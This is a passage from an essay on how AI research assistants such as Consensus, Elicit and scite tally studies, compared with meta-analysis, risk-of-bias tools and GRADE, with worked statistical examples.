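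An earlier version of the plot used statistical significance to combine outcomes within a study. Hilton Boon and Thomson removed that criterion to comply with Cochrane's rule, then redrew the plot for a review of whether warmer, more energy-efficient housing improves health. For general health, five studies had upward arrows, one had a downward arrow and one had a sideways arrow. Respiratory health had the same number of upward and downward arrows, but four sideways ones. The sign test ignores sideways arrows, so it gives a p-value of 0.22 for both outcomes, even though the plot shows that the respiratory evidence is much less clear.

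The sideways arrows can also make a result look stronger than it is. Hilton Boon and Thomson imagine 20 studies, of which eight are positive, one is negative and 11 are conflicting. The test leaves out the 11 conflicting studies and returns a p-value of about 0.04 from the other nine. They also advise against using the test where publication bias is suspected, which would rule it out for many questions people ask an assistant.

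The plot still doesn't show how large the effects are, and the 70% rule is somewhat arbitrary, because a study with two favourable outcomes out of three is "conflicting" while one with three out of four is positive. But it would be a better display than a single coloured bar, and a language model that can already extract a study's design, sample size and outcomes has most of the information required to draw one.

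### Counting what a field believes

Counting studies is easier to justify when the question is what researchers think. The share of papers that take each position is then close to what the reader wants to know, and low statistical power does not matter because the count does not estimate an effect size. The best-known example is *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013), which counted climate papers.

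The team collected 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011 that matched "global warming" or "global climate change". Two volunteers from a climate website rated each abstract on a scale from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection, without seeing the names of its authors or journal. They disagreed on 33% of the endorsement ratings at first and on 16% after reconsidering, and a third person settled the rest. Of all the abstracts, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% expressed uncertainty and 66.4% took no position. Among those that took a position, 97.1% endorsed it.

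Tol (2014) objects in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* that the sample was unrepresentative and the data were of low quality. The *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014) answers that Tol's slightly lower consensus figure depends on a calculation error that created about 300 nonexistent rejections. It adds that Tol agrees the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human causation.

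It is harder to decide how to count the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) updated the count in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, rating 3,000 abstracts of papers published from 2012 to 2020. They found four that were sceptical and 2,104 that took no position. Agreement is 99.53% if the abstracts that took no position are excluded, and 99.85% if the climate-related ones among them are counted as not dissenting. Lynas and colleagues prefer the second figure because, they argue, scientists who doubted human causation would be unlikely to publish study after study of the impacts of climate change without raising the question.

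*Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023), a critique of this update, calls that reasoning circular because it assumes the consensus it is meant to measure. The critique argues that the data allow any level of consensus from 32% to 99.8%, though it accepts that the low end is unrealistic. To test whether abstracts hide dissent, it also selected 50 papers that it judged to reject human causation, and found that the update's method would count 54% of their abstracts as supporting the consensus.

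This weakness barely changes the answer. If 54% of sceptical papers can't be identified from their abstracts, the four that Lynas and colleagues found imply about nine in total, or 0.3% of the climate-related sample. For 10% of the sample to be sceptical, more than 98% of the sceptical papers would have to be missed this way.

Cook and colleagues had more direct evidence, because they asked scientists to rate their own full papers. The scientists rated 2,142 papers, marking 1,342 as endorsing human causation and 39 as rejecting it. From the abstracts of the same papers, the volunteers had marked 791 as endorsing it and 12 as rejecting it. The abstracts therefore understated both agreement and dissent, and understated dissent proportionally more, but the share of endorsements among papers with a position fell only from 98.5% to 97.2% when full papers were rated. Only 14% of the scientists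 contacted replied, and those who did may not have been typical.

These counts measure acceptance, the second of the three meanings of consensus set out earlier. Of the 892 endorsing abstracts in the update, only 19 stated explicitly that humans are the main cause of recent warming. Many of the others were about impacts or ways to cut emissions, and assumed human causation without testing it. The counts are therefore good evidence of what the field believes, but evidence that the belief is correct has to come from the much smaller set of studies that examine the cause of warming.

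### When the field has not agreed

Language models now make it possible to attempt such counts on open questions. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this with high-temperature superconductivity, in which some materials carry current without resistance at temperatures that the conventional theory can't explain. That theory relies on electron–phonon coupling, in which vibrations of the crystal help electrons pair up. Physicists have proposed many alternatives.

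The team started with about 180,000 papers and kept the most-cited 10% from each year, nearly 18,000. A language model, guided by 25 expert-labelled examples, scored each paper from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine mechanisms. Only 5,446 papers supported any mechanism. Papers on one family of materials, the cuprates, dominate the collection, so an overall tally would partly reflect which materials are popular. The team therefore compared mechanisms within each family.

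It then changed the weights. Each paper's score $O_i$ was multiplied by its citation count $C_i$ and by a factor that favours newer research techniques:

$$O_i^{*} = Z\,O_i\,C_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-0.05\,(2026-t_j)}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of techniques the paper used, $t_j$ is the year technique $j$ was introduced, and $Z$ is a scaling constant. A technique from 2016 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one from 1986. Under these weights, support in the cuprates shifted towards a mechanism based on waves of electric charge. It also shifted away from electron–phonon coupling in single-element superconductors, where that is the conventional explanation.

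Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weighting brings out emerging reinterpretations. For the single-element materials, a simpler explanation is that physicists settled the question long ago with older techniques, which receive less weight in the formula. The weighted total is also hard to interpret as a measure of either what physicists believe or how good the evidence is, because it combines the two. Citations roughly measure influence on the field, which is relevant to belief, while the bonus for new techniques is a judgment about the quality of evidence.

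The scores were fairly stable when the team reworded the prompts or swapped in other OpenAI models, though they differed most between models. But this test used only 50 papers, and stable scores can still be wrong. The team acknowledges that the method doesn't fully separate findings from interpretations and can't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones. The result seems useful as a map of which ideas physicists have written about and when, but it doesn't show which mechanism is right.

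### Is the majority rarely wrong?

Some people defend ordinary counts of significant results even for questions about effects. The boldest defense is the Brookbush Institute's *Vote-counting (in Research Synthesis)*, a glossary entry from a company that sells fitness and rehabilitation education. Its author, who reports having written hundreds of reviews, cannot recall contradictory studies ever hiding a direction of effect that mattered to practice. The author argues that most topics in the field have a clear majority of studies pointing one way, some inconclusive ones and few or none pointing the other way. If ten studies find a benefit, three find no significant difference and a meta-analysis finds no trend, the author concludes that the meta-analysis is wrong.

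The company's counting rule is better than the one Light and Smith described. It is to choose treatment A "with reservations" if some studies favour A, none favour B and most find no significant difference. In the thirty-trial literature, with about five significant benefits and 25 nonsignificant results, this would usually give the right answer. But it also produces more false alarms. Given 30 trials of two equally good treatments, it would lead to choosing one over the other about half the time if one significant study counts as "some", and about 17% of the time if it takes two.

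The ten-to-three example is also not clear-cut. Ten significant benefits out of 13 would be almost impossible by luck if those were all the studies done. But the other three could be much larger and better designed than the ten, as the stronger studies were in the chess example, and then the meta-analysis might be closer to the truth.

An expert's memory is weak evidence that vote counting is rarely wrong, because a reviewer who counts votes and moves on will seldom find out about a mistake. A proper test would take a random sample of questions from the field and compare the majority verdict on each with later, more reliable evidence, such as a large preregistered trial (one whose researchers published their plan before collecting data). The sample would have to include treatments that don't work. If nearly every exercise programme does some good compared with no exercise, always answering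 "yes" would rarely be wrong either, and vote counting would need to do better than that. The sample would also have to be fairly large, because even with no errors in 100 questions, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. The Brookbush Institute's entry contains no such data.

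## The case for a tally as a first look, and how it fared in tests

A more modest defence of counting than the Brookbush Institute's is that the tally only has to help someone decide what to read next, so the majority of papers need not be right.

Tay compares a glance at the Consensus Meter to what Mike Caulfield, a writer on digital literacy, calls "reading the room", getting a rough sense of a literature before reading any paper closely. Tay recommends treating the Meter as a "conversation starter" and thinks it could be a good teaching tool for undergraduates if the teacher explains its limits. Tay adds that Consensus itself does not recommend reading the Meter as a small meta-analysis. LITFL calls the Meter a navigation aid that helps the user find studies that seem to disagree, then look for differences in their participants, comparisons, outcomes or length of follow-up that could explain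 why. The University of Northampton's *AI Tools for Research*, a library guide, recommends the Meter for finding evidence on both sides of a claim, which students can struggle to do with a traditional search.

The argument about disagreement seems the best of these. A written summary might say that "some studies" found no harm, leaving the reader to guess how many did and what the others found. A bar with four "no" papers out of 17 shows the number, and in a Deep report the coloured citations lead to those four papers. A student who would otherwise have read only the top three results can go straight to the papers that disagree.

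All of this depends on the user opening the papers, and the company's marketing doesn't encourage that. OpenAI's article about Consensus describes a tool that takes researchers "from question to conclusion in minutes instead of weeks", and quotes Salem, the co-founder, as saying "We don't want researchers wasting time double-checking every claim." In context, Salem is promising that the system won't invent an answer when it lacks evidence. That promise is reasonable, but it doesn't protect users against a lopsided count of real papers. Checking is also harder than it looks, because Tay found that the "details" button did not lead to the cited passage when it was deep in a paper's full text.

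### What the figures beside the count add

For each label, the Meter also shows the papers' average year, journal rank and citation count, along with the number of tier-one studies. These figures partly address two of Tay's six objections to the Meter.

A tally counts small studies as much as large ones. The number of tier-one studies helps a little, although a randomised trial can be tiny. Sample sizes appear in a separate table of papers, and a user can set a minimum sample size before searching. Also, nobody has appraised the studies. The tier-one tag and the journal rank are rough substitutes for appraisal, and the "rigorous journal" tag on individual papers is rougher still. That tag relies on SciScore, a program that checks whether papers report things like blinding and sample-size calculations, and it covers every journal in the top half of the ranking. Tay notes that SciScore's criteria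 suit biomedicine and may not carry over to economics or sociology.

The figures don't resolve Tay's other objections. They include no effect sizes and give no indication of unpublished studies, though Tay thinks the tool's wide search, which includes preprints, reduces that second problem somewhat. They also don't show whether the papers addressed the same question, or what "possibly" or "mixed" meant for a given paper.

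The average publication year of the "yes" and "no" papers can be informative. Tay has noticed questions where the "no" papers are more recent, which may mean that later work refuted earlier claims. But an average can also hide this pattern, because four "yes" papers from 2005 and four from 2023 have the same average year as eight papers from 2014.

Tay's best example of the display helping is the chess question, where splitting the votes by study design showed that none of the seven "yes" papers was tier-one. With so few papers, this could have been luck. Tay does not give the total number of tier-one papers, but suppose it was four out of 17. If a paper's design had no bearing on its label, the chance that all four would fall among the ten papers without a "yes" is

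$$\binom{10}{4}\Big/\binom{17}{4} = \frac{210}{2380} \approx 0.09.$$

With five tier-one papers, the chance would be about 0.04. So the split is weak evidence that better designs give more negative answers.

The split can also mislead. Randomised trials are expensive and often smaller than studies that compare existing groups of pupils. If chess had a modest real benefit, a larger share of the trials would fail to detect it and be labelled "no", even if both kinds of study were free of bias. This matters less where the tier-one papers are meta-analyses, which pool many trials.

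Still, Tay's reading is probably right, because the findings of the trials and reviews are worth knowing whether or not the weaker studies agree. But a list of the tier-one papers and their results would have given Tay the same information. The count mostly gave a wrong first impression, which the details then corrected.

### The tests at McGill

In September 2025 Jonathan Jarry of the McGill Office for Science and Society spent a few days trying to make Consensus fail, mostly in its free Quick mode. It did well when he tried to get it to make things up. It found no papers on "venous vitreous adenoma", a disease Jarry had invented, and identified a phrase from a well-known hoax paper as a hoax. But it described another invented disease, "rectal meningioma", as extremely rare. None of the citations Jarry checked was fake.

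The Meter did worse. For "Can ivermectin treat cancer?", the bar leaned heavily towards "yes", although the accompanying text said there was not enough evidence in humans. Jarry found similarly skewed bars for questions about craniosacral therapy for chronic pain, essential oils for memory, the health benefits of "ear seeds" (a form of ear acupressure) and whether skin absorbs fentanyl quickly enough to cause harm.

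The ivermectin result could occur even if the model misread nothing. If a paper reports that the drug shrank tumours in mice, "yes" is a defensible label, and the Meter counts that paper the same as a trial in patients. In its Cerebral Valley interview, the company says that its models extract whether a study used humans or animals, and that this affects how papers rank. So the system had the relevant information, but the bar did not reflect it. Something similar may explain the fentanyl result. Medical patches deliver fentanyl through the skin over many hours, and papers about them could easily earn a "yes" to a question about brief accidental contact. A more capable model would misread fewer papers, but these errors would remain as long as the program counted correct labels for the wrong question.

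These cases weaken the claim that a tally shows what prose can hide. For ivermectin and fentanyl, the prose included the crucial qualification that the bar left out.

Jarry's other tests used open-ended questions, which don't produce a Meter, so they tested the search and the written summary. Jarry got a favourable answer when asking about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that applies suction cups to the skin, but was told there was insufficient high-quality evidence when asking for the "scientific consensus" on it. The two answers also drew on different papers. The wording of a question can therefore affect a tally too, by changing which papers are found and counted.

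Jarry also asked three times in a row how safe acetaminophen is during pregnancy. All three answers mentioned a possible link with neurodevelopmental problems in the child, but only the third added that the mother's illness or fever, rather than the drug, might explain it. On low birth weight, two answers said that "some studies" had found no increased risk, while the other attributed the same finding to large studies and systematic reviews, which is much more reassuring. A tally by study design would have improved on the prose here.

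Amy Bergeron, a medical librarian at the Université de Montréal, got the sharpest contradiction when she asked about outcomes of pedicled flaps in rebuilding the mouth after cancer treatment. Surgeons move a pedicled flap of tissue while it is still attached to its own blood supply, but they detach a free flap and reconnect its vessels. Quick mode answered that pedicled flaps have more complications than free flaps, and Pro mode answered that they have fewer. Each reported using ten papers. When Jarry repeated the question, both modes answered "fewer". Bergeron shows the example in talks to persuade people to use such tools to find references, and then to read those references.

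These tests show that the failures can happen. Even one bar that contradicts its own text shows that Consensus has no reliable check against such contradictions. The tests can't show how often the failures happen, because Jarry set out to bait the system, chose several questions about dubious treatments, where believers write much of the literature, and did not report how many Meters looked fair. Three repeats are also too few to measure stability. If one run in five contained a serious error, a set of three runs would contain none about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

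The tests are also more than a year old and predate Scholar Agent, which Consensus introduced a month later for its Pro and Deep modes. Tay's review covers the newer system and describes the same unweighted count, so the ivermectin problem probably remains. It is harder to guess whether the answers have become more stable.

Jarry then asked eight assistants four questions, and their overall accuracy was good. All eight pointed out that the antipsychotic Seroquel is not a treatment for an eye disease, and did reasonably well on fentanyl in their prose. They differed most on acetaminophen. Consensus, Elicit, Gemini and ChatGPT mentioned that the mother's illness might explain the apparent risk, while Claude, Copilot, SciSpace and OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians, did not. These results are weak evidence of which assistant is best, because there was only one answer per tool or mode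 and Consensus varied so much between runs.

### Comparisons with systematic reviews

A fairer test uses questions that careful reviewers have already answered. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested the search stage of Elicit's paid version this way, using four completed reviews. They turned each review's question into a query, and Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant. It then screened them using criteria that Lau and Golder had matched to the original review's.

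| Review topic | Known eligible studies | Among Elicit's 500 | Kept after screening | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 27 | 16 | 27.6% |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 51 | 24 | 13 | 25.5% |
| Vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 | 69.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 | 35.6% |

On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. The second figure somewhat overstates how well the original searches did, because the list of eligible studies contains only those the original reviews included plus 11 that Elicit added, so it leaves out any study that both missed.

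Most of the losses came from ranking. Across the four reviews, 91 eligible studies were not among the 500, although 76 of them were in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searches. Screening removed another 34, often because some detail such as the participants' age range was uncertain. One study met every criterion but was excluded because it scored 4.8 and the cut-off required more than 4.8.

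A tally of the studies that Elicit kept may not resemble a tally of all the studies. For breast reconstruction, it kept 16 of 45. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the share of "yes" papers among them could differ from the share in the full set by about 20 percentage points either way. Elicit also kept some papers that should not have been counted. Eight were protocols, which set out a plan and have no results, and nine predated the cut-off year in the screening criteria.

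The study's results better support using Elicit as a way to start reading. About 42% of the papers it kept after screening were eligible, compared with less than 8% of the records from the reviewers' original searches, which had not yet been screened. Before screening, only about 6% of Elicit's 500 papers were eligible, which is close to the reviewers' figure. But a user would read the screened list, and it is a decent place to begin because about two in five of its papers are relevant.

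*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) compared Consensus, Elicit, scite, ChatGPT-5 and the medical database PubMed with four systematic reviews in cardiology. Together the five tools returned 316 different articles, which three experts rated without knowing which tool had found each one. The tools returned only about ten articles per query, so full coverage was not to be expected, but even combined they missed 26 of the reviews' 59 primary references (44%).

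The comparison also gives some evidence about which papers the tools tend to return. The median article from Consensus had 102 citations, compared with 31 for PubMed, and came from a journal with a higher impact factor (7.4 against 5.3). Its studies were not clearly larger. The median sample was 176 patients for Consensus and 110 for PubMed, and sample sizes did not differ to a statistically significant degree across the five tools. So Consensus selected for prominence much more clearly than for sample size. A user who takes a first look through such a tool will mostly see a field's well-known papers, which are more useful for learning what people are arguing about than for judging who is right.

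Both studies test which papers a tool finds, not whether a Meter's verdict agrees with a review's conclusion. Testing that agreement would settle most of the argument about using a tally as a first look. Research on these products has been slow to appear. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic Research* (2025), a review of the Consensus app, searched 210 databases in December 2024 and found relevant results in only four. A later review of AI in evidence synthesis, led by Harasgama (2026), still describes a significant gap in studies that compare AI approaches or test how well they work in practice.

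### Counting citations instead of studies

Scite, one of the tools in the cardiology comparison, has its own tally, which is easy to confuse with the Meter. It collects the passages in which later papers cite a given paper, and a language model labels each passage as supporting the paper's findings, contrasting with them or just mentioning them. The user sees a total for each label.

This tally is about one paper, whereas the Meter's is about a question. Suppose a chess trial from 2010 reported a gain in maths, and scite shows four supporting citations and one contrasting one. This would not mean that 80% of chess trials found a gain, because two of the supporting passages might come from the same later paper, and another from a review with no new data. A large trial that found no gain would be missing from the count if its report never cited the 2010 paper. The contrasting passage might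 dispute a detail of the method but accept the result.

Most citations are neutral mentions, so the supporting and contrasting totals are usually small, and a recent paper may have no citations of either kind. Researchers may also prefer to cite work that agrees with theirs.

For some purposes, scite's tally is still more useful than the Consensus Meter. Consensus ranks papers partly by citation count, which rises even when the people citing a paper are refuting it. scite's list of contrasting passages can alert a reader to a failed replication of a famous result and lead them to it. The tally is therefore a good first look at a single paper, but it doesn't show what the literature as a whole found.

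### A tally inside a clinical system

Developers are still building tallies into new systems. A 2026 example is SCEPTER, a program for clinicians presented in *Too much evidence, too little time*. It turns a description of a patient into three hypotheses, retrieves papers on each from PubMed and extracts claims from the abstracts. It then passes a directional consensus score, which is the larger side's share of all the claims, to the language model that writes the summary and the recommendations.

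SCEPTER already has the information for a better score. It multiplies each claim's quality rating by a weight for study design, which is 1.00 for a meta-analysis, 0.90 for a randomised trial, 0.35 for a case report and 0.25 for expert opinion. But the consensus score ignores these ratings. Suppose five case reports support a treatment and two meta-analyses find no effect. The consensus score is 5/7, or 0.71, which SCEPTER tags as "supportive". Adding up the design weights instead gives 1.75 for the treatment and 2.00 against it.

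SCEPTER ranks hypotheses by this score, supposedly from the best supported to the most contested. But the formula takes whichever side is larger, so a hypothesis that every claim opposes scores a perfect 1 and ranks as high as one that every claim supports. Only the accompanying tag distinguishes them. The program also merges claims with nearly identical wording before it counts, so five papers that report a finding in the same words count once instead of five times. This probably has little effect, since the program removed only about four duplicates per case out of 69 claims.

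One feature of SCEPTER does serve the purpose of a first look. It lists pairs of opposing claims on the same topic, with the papers behind them, and found about six pairs per case. A reader can then go to the studies and ask why they differ, without needing a percentage.

The developers tested SCEPTER on 150 cases from a university counselling service, and five psychologists rated the results. On five-point scales, they gave average ratings of 4.9 for whether the evidence justified the recommendations and 4.8 for how far they would trust them in a clinical decision. Nobody compared the recommendations with those of a systematic review or a guideline, or tested a version of the program with only the consensus score removed, so the ratings don't show whether the score helped or did harm. They suggest that these psychologists were willing to act on the output, which goes well beyond using it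 to decide what to read.

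## The case for weighting studies by precision and quality

The main alternative to a tally is meta-analysis. Most of its methods are variations on a weighted average, according to Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, the Cochrane Handbook's chapter on the subject. The simple version that combined the two chess trials earlier is inverse-variance weighting. If study $i$ has estimate $Y_i$ and standard error $SE_i$, the pooled estimate is

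$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum w_i Y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}.$$

The inverse-variance weighted average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{\sum w_i}$, where $w_i$ is one divided by the squared standard error of study $i$. If the studies all estimate the same effect, no other weights would give a smaller standard error. In similar trials, doubling the number of participants halves the squared standard error, so a trial's weight is roughly proportional to its size.

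### Three trials and two pooled answers

*Why vote-counting is bad* includes a hypothetical case in which two tiny trials outvote a much larger one. Suppose, for example, that two trials of 25 people each find an effect of 0.9 standard deviations, and a third trial of 550 people finds 0.02. If each trial has two groups of about equal size, the standard error is roughly $2/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of people in the trial. That is 0.4 for the small trials and 0.085 for the large one. Only the small trials are significant, so the vote is two to one for an effect.

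The inverse-variance weights are 6.25 for each small trial and 137.5 for the large one, which gives

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{6.25(0.9) + 6.25(0.9) + 137.5(0.02)}{150} = \frac{14}{150} \approx 0.09,$$

with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.25. The large trial has 92% of the participants and 92% of the weight.

This is a fixed-effect analysis, so its confidence interval normally rests on the assumption that all the trials estimate one true effect and differ only by chance. That is hard to believe here. If the true effect were 0.09, a trial of 25 people would show an effect of 0.9 or more only about 2% of the time, and two such trials would both do so about one time in 2,000.

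A random-effects analysis assumes instead that each trial has its own true effect, drawn from a distribution (usually a normal one), and it estimates the average of that distribution. The simplest version, the DerSimonian and Laird method, starts by measuring how widely the results scatter around the fixed-effect estimate:

$$Q = \sum w_i (Y_i - \hat{\mu})^2 \approx 8.87.$$

With $k = 3$ trials, luck alone would produce a $Q$ of about 2 on average. The method attributes the excess to real differences between the trials and converts it into $\tau^2$, the estimated variance of the true effects:

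$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i} = \frac{8.87 - 2}{23.44} \approx 0.29.$$

It then adds $\tau^2$ to each trial's squared standard error and recalculates the weights as $1/(SE_i^2 + \tau^2)$. These come to 2.21 for each small trial and 3.33 for the large one.

| | Estimate | 95% interval | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial of 25 people | 0.90 | 0.12 to 1.68 | 4% | 28.5% |
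| Second trial of 25 people | 0.90 | 0.12 to 1.68 | 4% | 28.5% |
| Trial of 550 people | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.19 | 92% | 43% |
| Fixed-effect pool | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.25 | | |
| Random-effects pool | 0.52 | −0.18 to 1.23 | | |

The large trial's weight falls from 22 times that of each small trial to 1.5 times, because $\tau^2$ is the same for every trial and is now much bigger than the large trial's own sampling error. If effects vary from place to place, we learn little about the average across places by measuring the effect very precisely in one of them, and a rough measurement somewhere else is worth nearly as much. As $\tau^2$ grows, the weights approach equality, as in a tally where each study counts once, and the pooled estimate approaches the plain average of the three results, 0.61.

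The random-effects interval is too wide for a careful reader to conclude much from it. But an assistant that reported only the 0.52 would describe a medium-sized effect, by the usual rule of thumb, even though 11 out of 12 participants were in a trial that found almost nothing.

Other reasonable methods change the result too. Restricted maximum likelihood, the default estimator of $\tau^2$ in Cochrane's software, gives 0.51 with an interval from −0.14 to 1.16. The Hartung–Knapp method, which accounts for the uncertainty in $\tau^2$, widens the DerSimonian and Laird interval to between −0.80 and 1.85. Deeks and colleagues write that neither kind of interval is fully satisfactory with so few studies, and advise reviewers with two or three studies to compare different methods.

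They don't give a universal rule for choosing between fixed and random effects, but two of their warnings apply here. First, reviewers should never base the choice on a statistical test for differences between studies. In this example that test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a program that switched models automatically would move from 0.09 to 0.52. Second, when small trials give systematically different results from large ones, perhaps because of bias, a random-effects analysis makes the bias worse. In that case, reviewers can present both analyses or neither, or test what happens when they exclude the small trials.

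The fixed-effect result is probably the better guide in this example, because the large effects come only from the tiny trials. Someone who expected the treatment's effect to vary widely from place to place could reasonably disagree. A pooled number is hard to interpret unless the assistant states which model produced it and how much the result changes under the other model.

Even a precise random-effects estimate can mislead if it is reported alone. In the earlier simulation where true effects averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, 30 trials gave an expected pooled interval of 0.12 to 0.48. That interval describes only the average effect. Most of the true effects would lie between about −0.5 and 1.1, and the treatment would do harm in roughly 23% of settings. Deeks and colleagues recommend also reporting a prediction interval, which estimates this wider range, when there are about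 five or more studies and the small ones don't differ systematically from the large ones.

Pooling also requires more accurate reading than counting does. A common mistake in extracting data is to read a standard error as a standard deviation. In a trial with 100 people per group, this would make the raw difference between the groups look ten times as precise as it was and multiply the trial's weight by 100. It would not affect a direction count.

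### How reviewers judge risk of bias

Inverse-variance weights reflect only how much chance could have affected a result. A badly run trial with 5,000 people gets more weight than a well-run trial with 500, so reviewers need a separate way to deal with bias.

Cochrane's recommended tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, which Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe in detail. It covers five domains:

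- how the researchers randomised people, and whether anyone could predict the next assignment;
- departures from the treatments the researchers had planned;
- missing outcome data;
- how the researchers measured the outcome;
- whether they chose which result to report after seeing the data.

For each domain, the reviewer answers factual "signalling questions", such as whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment. The answers can be "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm uses them to propose a judgement of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", which the reviewer can override with a written reason. The overall judgement is at least as bad as that of the worst domain, and it can be "high risk" if several domains have "some concerns".

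A chess trial could have sound randomisation, no dropouts and a published plan that the researchers followed, but the chess teachers might still mark the maths tests. A scale that gave a point for each domain would score this trial four out of five. Under RoB 2 it would probably be at high risk of bias, because generous marking could produce the whole effect even with good randomisation.

The assessment applies to one result rather than the whole paper, because a single quality rating can't show that some results are more open to bias than others. For example, if the same trial also recorded which pupils had moved school a year later, knowing who had played chess would hardly affect that record.

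These judgements are less objective than the forms suggest. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which different reviewers using RoB 2 often disagreed. It also describes three reviews that set different thresholds for calling a study high-risk. One review of trials required a single item at high risk, one review of cohort studies required two out of seven, and another required three out of eight. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two items reasonable and a higher one questionable, but they think nobody can establish the right threshold because nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias. The advantage over a tally is that reviewers write down their threshold and reasons, so a reader who disagrees can change the threshold and see whether the result changes.

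### Why quality scores fell out of favour

Multiplying each study's weight by a quality score can make a review's conclusions depend on which quality scale the reviewer chooses. In 1999, researchers applied 25 published scales to the same 17 trials comparing two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed almost no advantage for the newer form, while the low-quality trials showed a significant one. With seven others, the high-quality trials showed a significant advantage and the low-quality trials showed almost none. With the remaining 12, the two groups gave similar estimates.

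The overall scores did not significantly predict the trials' results, but one individual item did. When outcome assessors knew which drug each participant had received, trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average, though the interval ran from 1% to 57%. Adding that item to a dozen others had hidden its effect. *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, which describes RoB 2's predecessor, accordingly lists "Do not use quality scales" as its first principle. Its reasons are that such scales mix how well a trial was reported with how well it was run, and that their weights for different items are hard to justify.

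Greenland and O'Rourke (2001), in *On the bias produced by quality scores in meta-analysis*, raise the more fundamental objection that weighting by quality would give a biased estimate even if quality were a single quantity that reviewers could measure perfectly. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and two equally precise trials have estimates of 0 and 0.4. The first trial is sound and gets a quality score of 1, while the second is flawed and gets 0.5. The plain average is 0.2 and the quality-weighted average is 0.13, so weighting removes only a third of the bias. With nine such flawed trials, the quality-weighted average is 0.33, because together they outweigh the sound one.

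Flawed studies can still be worth including if their bias is small and they make the estimate much more precise. Greenland and O'Rourke argue that reviewers should test for this trade-off explicitly. They would prefer to model how results vary with each feature of study quality, then use the model to estimate the results higher-quality studies would produce. This requires more studies than most reviews have.

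The same objection applies to SCEPTER, the program for clinicians. Using its study-design weights in the consensus score would be better than ignoring them, but in the earlier example one more case report would be enough to outweigh the two meta-analyses, by 2.1 to 2.0.

Reviewers now usually deal with quality by deciding which studies to analyse. Boutron, Page and colleagues, in *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*, discuss restricting the main analysis to studies at lower risk of bias, with sensitivity analyses to check how much the restriction matters. When there is substantial evidence from low-risk studies, Guyatt and colleagues recommend using only those studies if the high-risk ones give importantly different results. If the results are similar, they recommend using all the studies and not marking the evidence down for bias.

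In the three-trial example, this could make the choice between fixed and random effects irrelevant. If the two small trials were at high risk of bias and the large one at low risk, the reviewer would report the large trial alone, with an effect of 0.02 and an interval from −0.15 to 0.19.

### From single studies to certainty

GRADE, a system that reviewers and guideline panels use widely, extends this judgement to the whole body of evidence for an outcome. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. In Core GRADE, a recent simplified version, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomised studies of treatments starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the level:

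- **Risk of bias:** flawed studies dominate the pooled estimate.
- **Imprecision:** the confidence interval includes values that would lead to different conclusions.
- **Inconsistency:** the results differ in ways that nobody can explain.
- **Indirectness:** the people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results may be missing.

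The problem behind the "yes" for ivermectin and cancer in Jarry's tests is indirectness. Even precise, consistent and well-run studies in mice can provide very uncertain evidence about patients.

Reviewers can also raise the level of certainty for rigorous non-randomised studies if the effect is large or if higher doses have larger effects. Guyatt and colleagues even describe a case where a study with no comparison group provides high-certainty evidence. Researchers used records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy and found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 people within 30 days. These events are so rare in people who haven't had the procedure that a control group would add almost nothing.

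The rule for imprecision shows why a count can't replace this kind of assessment. According to *Core GRADE 2 (2025)*, reviewers can choose the smallest difference that would matter to people and rate the evidence down if the confidence interval crosses that threshold. Suppose the large trial in the three-trial example is the only usable evidence and has no other problems. A vote count would record a single "no" whatever the threshold, but the reviewer's conclusion would depend on it. With a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, the whole interval lies below it, and the reviewer can report with high certainty that the treatment has little or no effect. With a threshold of 0.1, the interval crosses it and certainty drops to moderate.

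Two teams using GRADE can still reasonably set different thresholds or disagree about whether the patients in the trials resemble those in the question. But their disagreement is about something specific, whereas two people who disagree about what "41% yes" means may have nothing further to discuss.

### Citations, journals, labels and rigour scores

Full assessments take time, so assistants such as Consensus rely on cheaper signs of quality.

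Citation counts seem to be the weakest of these. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined papers that three large projects in psychology, economics and general science had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and only about 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. Nonreplicable papers may be cited more because surprising results attract attention and are also more likely to be false.

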